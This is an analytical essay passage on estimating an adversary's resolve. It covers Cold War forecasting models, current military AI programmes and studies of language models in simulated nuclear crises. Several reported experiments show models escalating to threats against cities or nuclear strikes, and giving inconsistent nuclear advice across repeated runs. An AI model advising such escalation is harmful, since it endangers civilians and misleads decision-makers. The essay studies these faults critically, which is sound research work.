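The experts who supplied the scores also pointed in the right direction 90 percent of the time, but the model was more precise. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) reports that, by Feder's count, the model hit the "bull's eye" about 60 percent of the time and the experts half as often. Feder also thought that the CIA's own analyses were vague even when they were right, according to *The New Nostradamus*. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from producing a number, since a vague forecast can't be counted as a precise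 hit.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on experts' political forecasts, was not convinced. He pointed out that a forecaster can be right 90 percent of the time by predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix. Beating individual experts is also fairly easy, and averaging several experts' forecasts is often enough.

Bueno de Mesquita replied that the CIA's questions were hard. They included who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and what stand Pakistan would take on the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. In 1984, he published a forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would dominate Iranian politics, with Khamenei slightly ahead. Five years later, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president.

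Bueno de Mesquita also tested his newest model against a forecast that nothing would change. The model used data from 1980 to predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. The no-change forecast had smaller errors on average in the 1980s, and the model did better after about 1990. This is weaker evidence than a forecast published in 1980 would have been, because he designed the model after he knew that many countries had become democratic. The model also took about ten years to beat the no-change forecast, so it would be of little use in a crisis.

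A better test would compare the model with a plain weighted average of the same scores. Researchers have run similar tests on European Union decisions. Bueno de Mesquita's model did well in 1994, but some alternatives were more accurate in a larger test in 2006. A weighted average much like the one for the reef was among the best. He reports that his newest model beats the alternatives from 2006, though another recent model may be better.

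It's therefore unclear how much the simulated arguments add. Scholz and colleagues note that Bueno de Mesquita has not publicly described how he interviews experts and turns their answers into scores. Much of the model's success may come from asking experts which people matter, what those people want and how much they care. A decision aid could easily copy that part.

Policon's record is also only indirect evidence about estimates of resolve. The published CIA questions mainly concern which policy a government would adopt or who would hold power, and none concerns how much punishment a government would bear before changing its policy.

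### The computer that watched for an American attack

The KGB developed its model, VRYAN, in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. The name was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a partly declassified review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB).

VRYAN compared the two superpowers using 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data. Its designers reportedly chose factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War. They fixed American power at 100 and thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, is said to have received monthly reports.

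By 1984, the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the Politburo that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The board relays a claim, whose source the government has blacked out, that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had planned this, and it could not tell how much VRYAN influenced Soviet leaders. It suspected that they might trust a computer model because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

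The model's main weakness was that KGB analysts assumed, before they entered any data, that the United States might attack if it became much stronger than the Soviet Union. They therefore treated a measure of relative strength as a warning of attack. If American power grew by a third and Soviet power stayed the same, a Soviet score of 60 would fall to 45, whether American leaders were planning a war or had ruled one out.

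From 1981, VRYAN was also the name of a huge effort to collect signs of Western war preparations. KGB officers in London had orders to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. When they reported a local campaign for blood donors, Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. The officers also sent a newspaper story about cruise missiles as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance".

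Most of these officers had become sceptical of the effort, but they kept sending what Moscow wanted. The board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which made them more worried. If officers look for and record only signs of war, their reports can never lower the estimated danger. A modern system that searches millions of documents for signs of hostility could make the same mistake much faster.

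### What American analysts missed

In November 1983, NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. American intelligence agencies nevertheless wrote in two 1984 estimates that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their warnings were propaganda.

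The board concluded that the fear had been real, that the estimates had understated the risk to the United States and that relations might have been on a "hair trigger". It called this account plausible rather than final. But documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that some Soviet leaders were exaggerating the danger to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Europe, and the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that there had been no real war scare over Able Archer.

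The board's criticism of the agencies' method is convincing even if the fear was exaggerated. The agencies had chosen one explanation and explained away the facts that didn't fit. The board recommended giving each major explanation two numbers, the probability that it is correct and the harm from wrongly rejecting it.

Suppose analysts in 1984 had seen a 60 percent chance that Soviet warnings were propaganda, a 25 percent chance that they came from a power struggle in Moscow and a 15 percent chance that the fear was real. If the harm from wrongly rejecting these explanations is 1, 2 and 50, the expected harms are 0.6, 0.5 and 7.5, so the least likely explanation deserves the most attention. That could mean changing a military exercise so that it looks less like the start of a war.

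The KGB could have defended VRYAN in much the same way, though, because missing a real attack would have been the worst mistake. Analysts who use the board's method should therefore also estimate the harm from acting on a false alarm, which could have led the Soviet Union to start the war it feared.

### Current programmes in the United States and China

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to build a much broader model of an adversary. It announced the programme in December 2024 as "Theory of Mind", according to The Sociable's *DARPA seeks an algorithmic 'Theory of Mind' to predict, manipulate future behaviors* (2024), and soon renamed it Kallisti. DARPA's *Kallisti* (2025), a summary for possible contractors, says the programme aims to model an adversary's beliefs about its situation, "risk and reward structures" and strategies. Human experts and algorithms would then explore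 possible courses of action in simulations.

Separating beliefs from rewards improves on VRYAN, but it is difficult because the same behaviour can fit different combinations of the two. Suppose the holder withdraws from the reef. It might have a critical risk of 25 percent and have estimated a 40 percent chance that the claimant would fight, or a critical risk of 50 percent and have estimated a 60 percent chance. If later news lowers its estimate by 12 points, the first holder still stays away, because 28 percent is above its limit, but the second sends its ships back, because 48 percent is below its limit. A model trained only to reproduce the withdrawal couldn't predict which would happen.

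Proposals for Kallisti were due in April 2025. The public listing gives no date for a contract award, so the project's progress is unclear.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes another programme, Project Grant, which is meant to make deterrence less static and speculative and to produce "interpretable results". Deterrence results are unusually hard to interpret, because an adversary that was deterred looks the same as one that never planned to attack. Suppose an adversary has a 5 percent chance of attacking in a given year, and pressure either lowers this to 2 percent or has no effect. An analyst who starts out 50 percent confident that the pressure works should be only 51 percent confident after a year without an attack. Neither Kallisti nor Project Grant seems to have published forecasts that outsiders could score.

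Most information about Chinese work comes from researchers' own papers and press reports about them. In 2018, the South China Morning Post reported that China's foreign ministry was using an early system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences to help assess foreign policy risks. In 2024, the newspaper described an experiment in which military researchers gave Chinese language models information about the forces in the 2011 intervention in Libya. The models correctly predicted the American military's next move, but this is weak evidence of foresight because their training data probably included accounts of the intervention.

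The same newspaper reported in 2024 that a Chinese military college had built an AI commander for large computer war games. It imitates experienced Chinese commanders, so it may be a better model of how China's own officers think than of how an opponent would. None of these reports shows that China can estimate a foreign government's resolve any better than the United States can.

### What Maven did in the Iran war

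The Maven Smart System, the military AI that the United States has used most visibly against an adversary, doesn't model resolve. It runs on software from Palantir, combines intelligence, and helps commanders choose and manage targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war and 13,000 in the first month.

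Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that such systems don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Their mistake resembles the American army's use of body counts in Vietnam. In both wars, commanders had plenty of data on the damage they were doing but very little on whether it was bringing the enemy closer to conceding.

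Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, goes further and argues that strategic air power failed against Iran even with AI's help. That is a fair judgement of the campaign so far, but it doesn't show that AI made the result worse. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what their designers intended. An air force that found its targets more slowly might have had no more success with Iran's leaders.

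Speed has other drawbacks. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that human analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations. That is hard when they have little time to review each target, and it would be harder with an estimate of resolve, because they could not check it against a photograph.

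Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Checking an estimate of Iran's resolve would mean comparing its behaviour with a forecast that it would concede by a given date, instead of counting targets. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, had reportedly told Washington that he had mostly exhausted his list of targets, and Iran was still fighting.

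## How well do language models read an opponent's resolve?

The military's targeting software doesn't forecast what an enemy government will do next, but analysts can ask a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most direct test of such forecasts so far, in which models predicted each other's moves in 21 simulated nuclear crises.

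### Twenty-one simulated crises

Payne used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army.

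In each turn, a model first assessed how well its opponent's actions matched its announcements and whether the opponent followed through on its threats. It then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced a move and chose its actual move, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to anticipate the other.

The models chose from 30 moves described in words. Payne gave each move a number that the models could not see. These are some of them:

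| Move | Value |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 |
| Large military exercises | 40 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 125 |
| Nuclear test as a demonstration | 250 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
| Threat to destroy major cities | 850 |
| Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 1000 |

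The side that made the more aggressive move generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that raised them one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Payne measured the error of each forecast as the distance on this scale between the predicted move and the real one.

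| Model | Average error | Average underestimate of the opponent | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much. Claude's errors in the two directions almost cancelled out.

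Payne's main text presents the average errors as results from open-ended games, which had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. But the appendix gives the same figures for the whole tournament. The figures probably include the games with deadlines, because they are based on about 650 forecasts, roughly the number two players would make over all 329 turns.

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but accuracy is hard to judge on this scale. Only 97 points separate a diplomatic protest from all-out conventional war, so if a model confused the two, its error would be no larger than GPT-5.2's average error. A model that always predicted a border incursion (50 points) would be within 50 points of every conventional move.

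Payne also reports no simple baseline, such as a forecast that the opponent will repeat its last move. Suppose an opponent announces nine times in a row that nuclear weapons are under consideration (125), then threatens to destroy cities (850). The simple forecast is right eight times and wrong by 725 points once. Its average error is about 81, lower than that of any of the three models, although it missed the threat to destroy cities, which was the most important move to predict.

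The ranking of the models is uncertain too, because they faced different opponents and conditions. GPT-5.2's game against its own copy lasted 40 turns, and neither side went above 125, so about 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts were about an unusually calm opponent. By Payne's count, Gemini played 10 of its 14 games under a deadline, while Claude played only 6 of its 14 under one. Some of the worst misses occurred in deadline games. Companies have released stronger models since February, and these may forecast better, but researchers would still need a baseline to tell.

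### Restraint mistaken for weakness

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. It usually held back, and its opponents took advantage. In games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight, and the average value of its moves rose from 78 to 200.

GPT-5.2's opponents failed to predict its escalation. On the eleventh turn of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that its "resolve may be cracking". Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won.

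Gemini made a similar mistake on the last turn of two games. In one, it predicted all-out conventional war because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into an attack on cities. In the other, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strategic strike, but predicted only a threat against military forces.

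These forecasts treated restraint as a fixed trait, but an opponent may hold back because it still has time. Early in a game, GPT-5.2 still had a chance to recover later. At the deadline, holding back meant certain defeat, so it had more to lose by conceding and more reason to take big risks. A government under blockade might likewise hold back for months, then attack when its money is about to run out.

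The deadlines may not explain the whole change, because some of those scenarios also had higher stakes. In one, the players were told that defeat would destroy their political system and that they had to consider all options. In another, they were told that whoever struck first would probably survive.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) isolated the effect of a known deadline more cleanly. In each round of a simple game, two models chose whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking alone, second best if neither side attacked, third best if both did, and worst if only the other side attacked. Every game could last up to ten rounds, but Chupilkin told the players this in only one version.

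War broke out in 65 percent of games when the players didn't know how long the game would last, and in every game when they did. In the tenth and last round, a player has no future peace to protect, so it should attack. Its opponent can work this out and has a reason to attack in the ninth round, and so on back to the start. Letting players who didn't know the game's length exchange messages reduced wars from 65 to 42.5 percent of games.

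A forecasting tool should therefore account for deadlines, but it shouldn't assume that governments respond to them as strongly as these models did. Governments often postpone their own deadlines, which the players in these games couldn't do.

### What the resolve ratings measured

The ratings of resolve are harder to assess than the forecasts because there was no correct answer to compare them with. In open-ended games, opponents gave Claude and GPT-5.2 the highest rating for resolve about equally often, 46 and 43 percent of the time respectively, even though Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models and GPT-5.2 lost all of its own.

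This may be because Payne defined resolve as following through on stated objectives. A player that keeps a promise of restraint is reliable, but it may be unwilling to risk or suffer much. A model asked to rate an adversary's resolve may rate honesty instead unless the prompt defines resolve. The ratings did change with behaviour, though. In games with deadlines, GPT-5.2 got the highest rating 67 percent of the time.

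The models also tended to treat an opponent's accidental moves as deliberate. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended. Opponents took such moves as signs of bad faith or aggression. An analyst makes the same mistake by assuming that a foreign cabinet ordered everything its coastguard did.

The games provide almost no evidence about pain tolerance. Eight of the 30 available moves were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. A forecaster who always predicted no concession would have been right every time. Payne's results therefore can't show whether a model can predict when an opponent will give in, which is what a government running a blockade most wants to know.

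### The opponents were other models

Even perfect forecasts in these games would have shown only that language models can predict other language models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data on models, not on the people who make decisions in real crises.

Panda and Reddie also suggest why models might overestimate a government's resolve. Nuclear powers publicly exaggerate their willingness to use their weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts seldom reach a model's training data. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie don't test it, and GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' resolve when predicting them.

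The rules of a game can also make a simulated government look more resolved. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players went to nuclear war.

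They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in other ways, such as letting players write their own moves. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who simulates an adversary. If the prompt says a government is determined to win the reef, the simulation will probably show a determined government, and the analyst will have supplied the resolve that the model was supposed to estimate.

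*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no government should use language-model war games to inform policy or crisis decisions without a safety case that others can audit. Matlin would instead use the games to find faults in the models. Payne's games have been useful in this way because they exposed a change in GPT-5.2 that a test without deadlines would have missed.

### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

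When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coastguard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, stopped exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found this mix of pressure and deniability realistic.

But the experts thought ChatGPT's Russia was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion, and one expert called it logical and measured. It also raised the pressure step by step, almost regardless of what NATO did. That is a serious fault in a tool for estimating resolve, because its users want to know how the adversary would react to their choices.

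The George Mason prompt explains some of this behaviour. It penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest in Russia. It gave the most weight to President Putin's regime but didn't describe his attitude to risk or what might provoke him. Its player was cautious, whereas Payne's players, whose rules rewarded aggression, were aggressive. In both cases, the designers strongly influenced how resolved the simulated government seemed.

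The experts' verdict is evidence of whether the simulated behaviour is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether it is accurate. People may remember Russia's most dramatic moves best and expect too many of them. Russia could well stay calm in a dispute over a drilling platform, and Wolfe acknowledges that the accuracy of simulated behaviour is inherently difficult to check.

### Would a profile of the leader help?

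Wolfe recommends giving the model a profile of the leader, including their tolerance for risk, their personal triggers and the point at which they might overreact. Wolfe suggests making the simulated leader much more willing to take risks after a humiliation.

A profile like this would probably make the game more lifelike. But if its designers write that humiliation makes Putin reckless, the simulated Putin will become reckless when humiliated. Analysts can use the model to work out what follows from that belief, but not to test whether it is true. The KGB's computer model had the same weakness, since its designers had assumed that a stronger America might attack.

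A model may also fail to follow the profile it is given. Payne described one fictional leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Each model played both leaders, and Payne reports that it kept its distinctive style in both roles. If so, a simulation of Putin may mostly reflect the model's own style.

Simulations of whole governments have a similar problem. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American attempts to acquire Greenland. All eight became more aggressive when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought aggression nearly back to its usual level.

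Adl and Williams also estimated, from the models' choices, how much weight each model gave to self-interest, fairness, norms and keeping commitments. Chinese models gave power a different weight than Western ones did. An estimate of Denmark's resolve could therefore change with the software supplier, even if nothing has happened in Denmark.

Some simulations also remove the secrecy that makes resolve hard to judge. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) prompts one model to make decisions for five governments. A model that writes every side's decisions and the reasons for them doesn't have to infer what an opponent is hiding.

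### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 invented scenarios to test whether eight models gave the same answer when asked the same question twice. The AI company Scale AI and the think tank CSIS built the benchmark to examine models before governments use them to inform decisions, according to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026).

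Half of the scenarios (76) concern escalation. In these, a model advises a nuclear-armed country whether to avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers asked each question five times, shuffling the options each time.

Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Gemini, the most consistent model on these prompts, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

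Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 30 percent of runs. Five runs will all give the same recommendation only about 17 percent of the time, and it would take around 320 runs to estimate the 30 percent to within 5 points. Even then, the figure would measure how often the model recommends a threat, not the chance that the country would make one, unless someone had checked such figures against what countries really do.

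The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or strike an average of 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed a model's rate by at most 8 percentage points.

The difference between countries might reflect prejudice or real differences in nuclear policy. Jensen and colleagues can't tell which, because the scenarios have no correct answers and no human experts answered them for comparison. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Governments have reasons to misrepresent their intentions, so a tool should weigh such promises as evidence instead of just repeating them.

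### Can prompting or training correct these faults?

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five earlier models run eight countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated early on, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when they did so. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the details of the scenario. According to Payne, the models also failed to represent meaningful differences between players, which they would need to do to estimate a particular adversary's resolve.

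Simple changes can make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Telling it to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the average escalation score by 57 percent. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, reduced the score by up to 48 percent.

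More reasoning may not be enough without such instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk of catastrophic actions.

Training also seems to matter. The model that escalated most in Rivera and colleagues' study was the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers. Payne suspects that this kind of training made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate until a deadline overcame the effect, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

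None of these changes is known to improve a model's assessment of an opponent. Making a simulated government calmer improves accuracy only if the real government is calm. GPT-5.2's forecasts already underestimated aggression, so a prompt to consider de-escalation could make them worse.

Analysts could instead correct the forecasts afterwards, for example by adding 43 points to each of GPT-5.2's. That would remove the average bias but hardly help with the worst mistakes. The 11 percent of its forecasts that were at least 200 points too low contribute at least 22 points to that bias. After the correction, they would all still be at least 157 points too low, and many forecasts that had been nearly right would be too high.

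## How should a tool represent resolve?

A language model's forecast of an opponent's next move doesn't show the assumptions behind it about the opponent's stakes, money or decision-makers, so an analyst who disagrees with the forecast can't tell what to correct. A crisis tool should represent these assumptions separately and combine them by explicit rules. The best candidate for representing resolve is a probability distribution over how ready the opponent is to concede. This readiness is a latent variable, which nobody can observe directly and a model has to infer from its effects. Each estimate should apply to one issue, one decision-maker and one date.

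### What simpler designs leave out

The simplest alternative is a single score for resolve. Suppose two governments are each fighting a stronger attacker. The first values what it is defending at 100 and sees a 40 percent chance of keeping it. The second values it at 50 and sees an 80 percent chance. Both expect costs of 25. By Pape's formula, fighting on is worth 15 to each, so they get the same score. Then each loses a battle that cuts its chance of success by 20 percentage points. Fighting on is now worth −5 to the first government, which concedes, and 5 to the second, which doesn't. A user who saw only the original scores would have had no warning that the two governments would respond differently.

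A written judgement can hold more detail, but "resolved, though under growing strain" could mean a concession next week or in two years. If the wording becomes gloomier between Monday and Friday, readers can't tell how much the judgement changed or which report caused the change.

A language model can also play the opposing leader, as ChatGPT did in the George Mason war game. Wolfe reports that its explanations tended to describe what a move achieved instead of why it was better than the alternatives. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, although Russia does not sell liquefied gas to Poland. Role-play does not estimate how likely each move is, and the frequency of moves across a hundred runs would mostly reflect the model's tendencies. It can still suggest moves that analysts have overlooked.

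### Five quantities to keep separate

A tool should have separate entries for the opponent's stakes, its expected success, the costs it is bearing, the domestic penalties for conceding and its endurance. The Philadelphia Inquirer's May 2026 report on the American blockade of Iran contains evidence on most of them:

| Quantity | Evidence in May 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Washington wanted Iran to stop enrichment, surrender its uranium and reopen the strait | How much Iran's leaders valued each of these |
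| Expected success | A US official thought the leaders were increasingly confident of outlasting American political will | The leaders' own estimate |
| Costs borne | The White House put Iran's losses at $500 million a day | A figure from someone with no interest in the blockade's success |
| Domestic penalties | The official thought the leaders could suppress resistance | What hardliners would do to a leader who conceded |
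| Endurance | The CIA expected 90 to 120 days, maybe longer, before more severe hardship | When the state would be unable to pay its forces |

Separate entries for stakes and endurance make it easier to see what a new development changes. If Iran began moving oil by rail through Central Asia, its endurance would rise but its stakes would stay the same. If Washington dropped its demand for the uranium, Iran would have less to lose by conceding, but it would have no more money than before.

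The drawback is that a tool can't infer five hidden quantities from one opponent's behaviour. A government that holds out for six months may care a great deal about the issue, or may just expect the blockade to end soon. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* estimated only each country's cost of backing down, and its structural model still needed 15 years of data and strong assumptions about the game. A crisis tool needs separate evidence for each quantity, such as budgets to estimate endurance or captured documents to estimate expected success, and should use a wide range where it has no evidence.

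### One government, several limits

A government's breaking point depends on whose consent it needs to back down. Suppose that in the reef dispute, the finance ministry has a 90 percent chance of being ready to withdraw within six months, the prime minister 50 percent and the navy 10 percent, and that they make up their minds independently. The chance that the government will be ready to withdraw is 50 percent if the prime minister decides alone, 4.5 percent if all three must agree, and 95.5 percent if any one of them can force a withdrawal.

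Ministers also influence each other and read the same news. If the navy is never ready before the prime minister, and the prime minister is never ready before the finance ministry, the last two figures become 10 and 90 percent. The rule for reaching a decision still matters more than a small error in estimating any one person's limit.

An analyst who doesn't know the rule can weight the estimate under each possible rule by that rule's probability. With a 70 percent chance that the prime minister decides alone and a 30 percent chance that all three must agree independently, the estimate is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 4.5, or about 36 percent.

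This uncertainty is large in Iran. *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* (Bucy 2026) argues that the Tehran the world knew died with Ali Khamenei, and treats even the whereabouts and physical condition of his son and successor as open questions. An estimate of Iran's resolve made in January was about a different decision-maker. Designers can also leave out an important actor. The George Mason prompt gave weights to two Russian intelligence services but omitted the GRU, the military intelligence agency that runs many of Russia's deniable operations.

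### Four months without a concession

Suppose an analyst thinks a blockaded government is one of three types, which differ in how likely they are to concede in any month of the blockade. The analyst starts with the probabilities in the third column, and four months pass without a concession.

| Type | Monthly chance of conceding | Starting probability | Chance of holding out for four months | Probability after four months |
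|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 30% | 50% | 24% | 24% |
| Moderate | 10% | 30% | 66% | 39% |
| Stubborn | 2% | 20% | 92% | 37% |

To get the last column, the tool multiplies each starting probability by the chance that such a government would have held out this long. The results are 0.120, 0.197 and 0.184, which add up to 0.501. The tool then divides each result by that total to get the new probabilities.

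The chance of a concession in the first month was 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 18.4 percent. The same sum with the new probabilities gives 11.8 percent for the fifth month. The estimate fell because the analyst has learned that the government is probably not the soft type, not because the government changed. It will keep falling with each month without a concession.

### What changes if damage accumulates

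The calculation above assumes that a government is no more likely to concede in its fifth month under blockade than in its first, even though reserves run down and factories close over that time. Suppose instead that each type's monthly chance of conceding rises by 5 percentage points every month. By the fifth month, it would have risen from 30 to 50 percent for the soft type, from 10 to 30 percent for the moderate type and from 2 to 22 percent for the stubborn type.

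After four quiet months, the probabilities of the three types are about 22, 40 and 38 percent, almost the same as before, but the chance of a concession in the fifth month is now 31 percent. Two analysts could therefore agree about the type of government they face while one thinks a concession in the next month is more than twice as likely as the other does.

The two assumptions can support opposite policies. Suppose a month of blockade costs the blockading government 1.5 and it values a concession at 10. Another month is worthwhile if it brings more than a 15 percent chance of a concession. Both analysts would start the blockade, because both put the first month's chance at 18.4 percent. After four months, the first analyst's estimate has fallen below 15 percent and will keep falling, so that analyst should recommend ending the blockade or asking for less, while the second should recommend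 continuing.

Some commentary on Iran makes a version of the second argument. The Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) expects Iran's leaders to fight back before giving in but argues that time is against them. The Washington Institute's *The Case for a Stalemate With Iran* recommends keeping the blockade and gradually adding pressure. Both could be right, but four months without a concession would barely help an analyst choose between the two assumptions. The probability of such a period is 50 percent if the chance of a concession stays steady and 35 percent if accumulating damage raises it. An analyst who started out evenly divided should then favour the first assumption by only 59 to 41.

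The historical record is also a poor guide here, because the governments that concede earliest drop out of it. *Heterogeneity's ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes the same effect in populations of people, animals and machines. Those at highest risk tend to die or fail first, so the group's death or failure rate can follow a very different pattern from each member's risk. In *The Deviant Dynamics*, also by Vaupel and Yashin, each individual's risk rises faster than the group's observed rate.

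If each type's chance of conceding grew by a quarter every month, each would be about 2.4 times as likely to concede in the fifth month as in the first. But the average chance among the governments still holding out would rise only from 18.4 to 21.5 percent. A researcher who looked at the average might conclude that accumulated damage hardly mattered. A better test would compare blockades of equal length that did different amounts of damage.

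A tool should show both forecasts. Averaging them with weights of 59 and 41 gives about 20 percent, which looks moderate but is neither analyst's view.

### Blockades that end before anyone concedes

The Cox model in Kertzer's experiment is a survival model, which estimates how likely an event is at each moment if it hasn't happened yet. These models suit blockades because they can also be fitted to censored cases, in which the event hadn't happened by the time observation ended.

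In five invented blockades, three governments conceded, in the second, fourth and sixth months, and the attacker gave up in the other two cases after three and ten months. If the chance of conceding was the same every month, the best estimate of it is the number of concessions divided by the total months of blockade, which is 3/25, or 12 percent. Discarding the two unfinished cases would give 3/12, or 25 percent, and counting them as concessions would give 5/25, or 20 percent. Both methods would make blockades look more effective than they were.

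A tool should record the first American blockade of Iran as 66 days without Iran accepting the main US demands, not as a government that gave in on day 66. It is less clear how to treat the second blockade, because Iran had presumably not fully recovered from the first when the second began.

Standard survival models also assume that observation stops for reasons unrelated to how close the opponent was to conceding. In practice, attackers probably give up sooner on stubborn opponents. The data then omit the months in which those opponents would have held out, so the 12 percent estimate is too high. If attackers instead lift blockades because a deal is near, the estimate is too low.

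A case can also end in escalation rather than concession. Rothman (2026), in *Will Iran Try to Break Out of the Blockade?*, argues that Iran's rulers know they are in dire straits, and a government in that position may escalate. A model should estimate the monthly chance of escalation separately, since it may also rise with the damage. Otherwise, a user might mistake a growing chance that the case will end for a growing chance of success.

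### How to enter a new report

The CIA tried a suitable method for handling evidence decades ago. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes trials in which analysts judged only how much more likely each new report would be if war was coming than if it wasn't. A computer used this figure, called the likelihood ratio, to update the odds of war, so analysts didn't keep restating how likely war was. If troops are twice as likely to move to a border before a war as at other times, the ratio is 2, and the computer doubles the odds.

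Most reports should change an estimate only slightly. In an example from Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an analyst sees a 10 percent chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst judges such a remark 99 percent likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80 percent likely if it isn't, so the estimate rises only to 12 percent.

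A tool that models three types of opponent needs to report a probability for each. Suppose that after four quiet months the blockaded government secretly asks a neutral country to mediate. The analyst thinks the chance of such a request in a given month is 40 percent for a soft government, 20 percent for a moderate one and 10 percent for a stubborn one. After the request, the probabilities of the three types become 45, 37 and 17 percent. If each type's monthly chance of conceding stays constant, the estimated chance of a concession in the fifth month rises from 11.8 to 17.7 percent. The analyst shouldn't also enter the absence of a concession as evidence, because the survival model already accounts for it.

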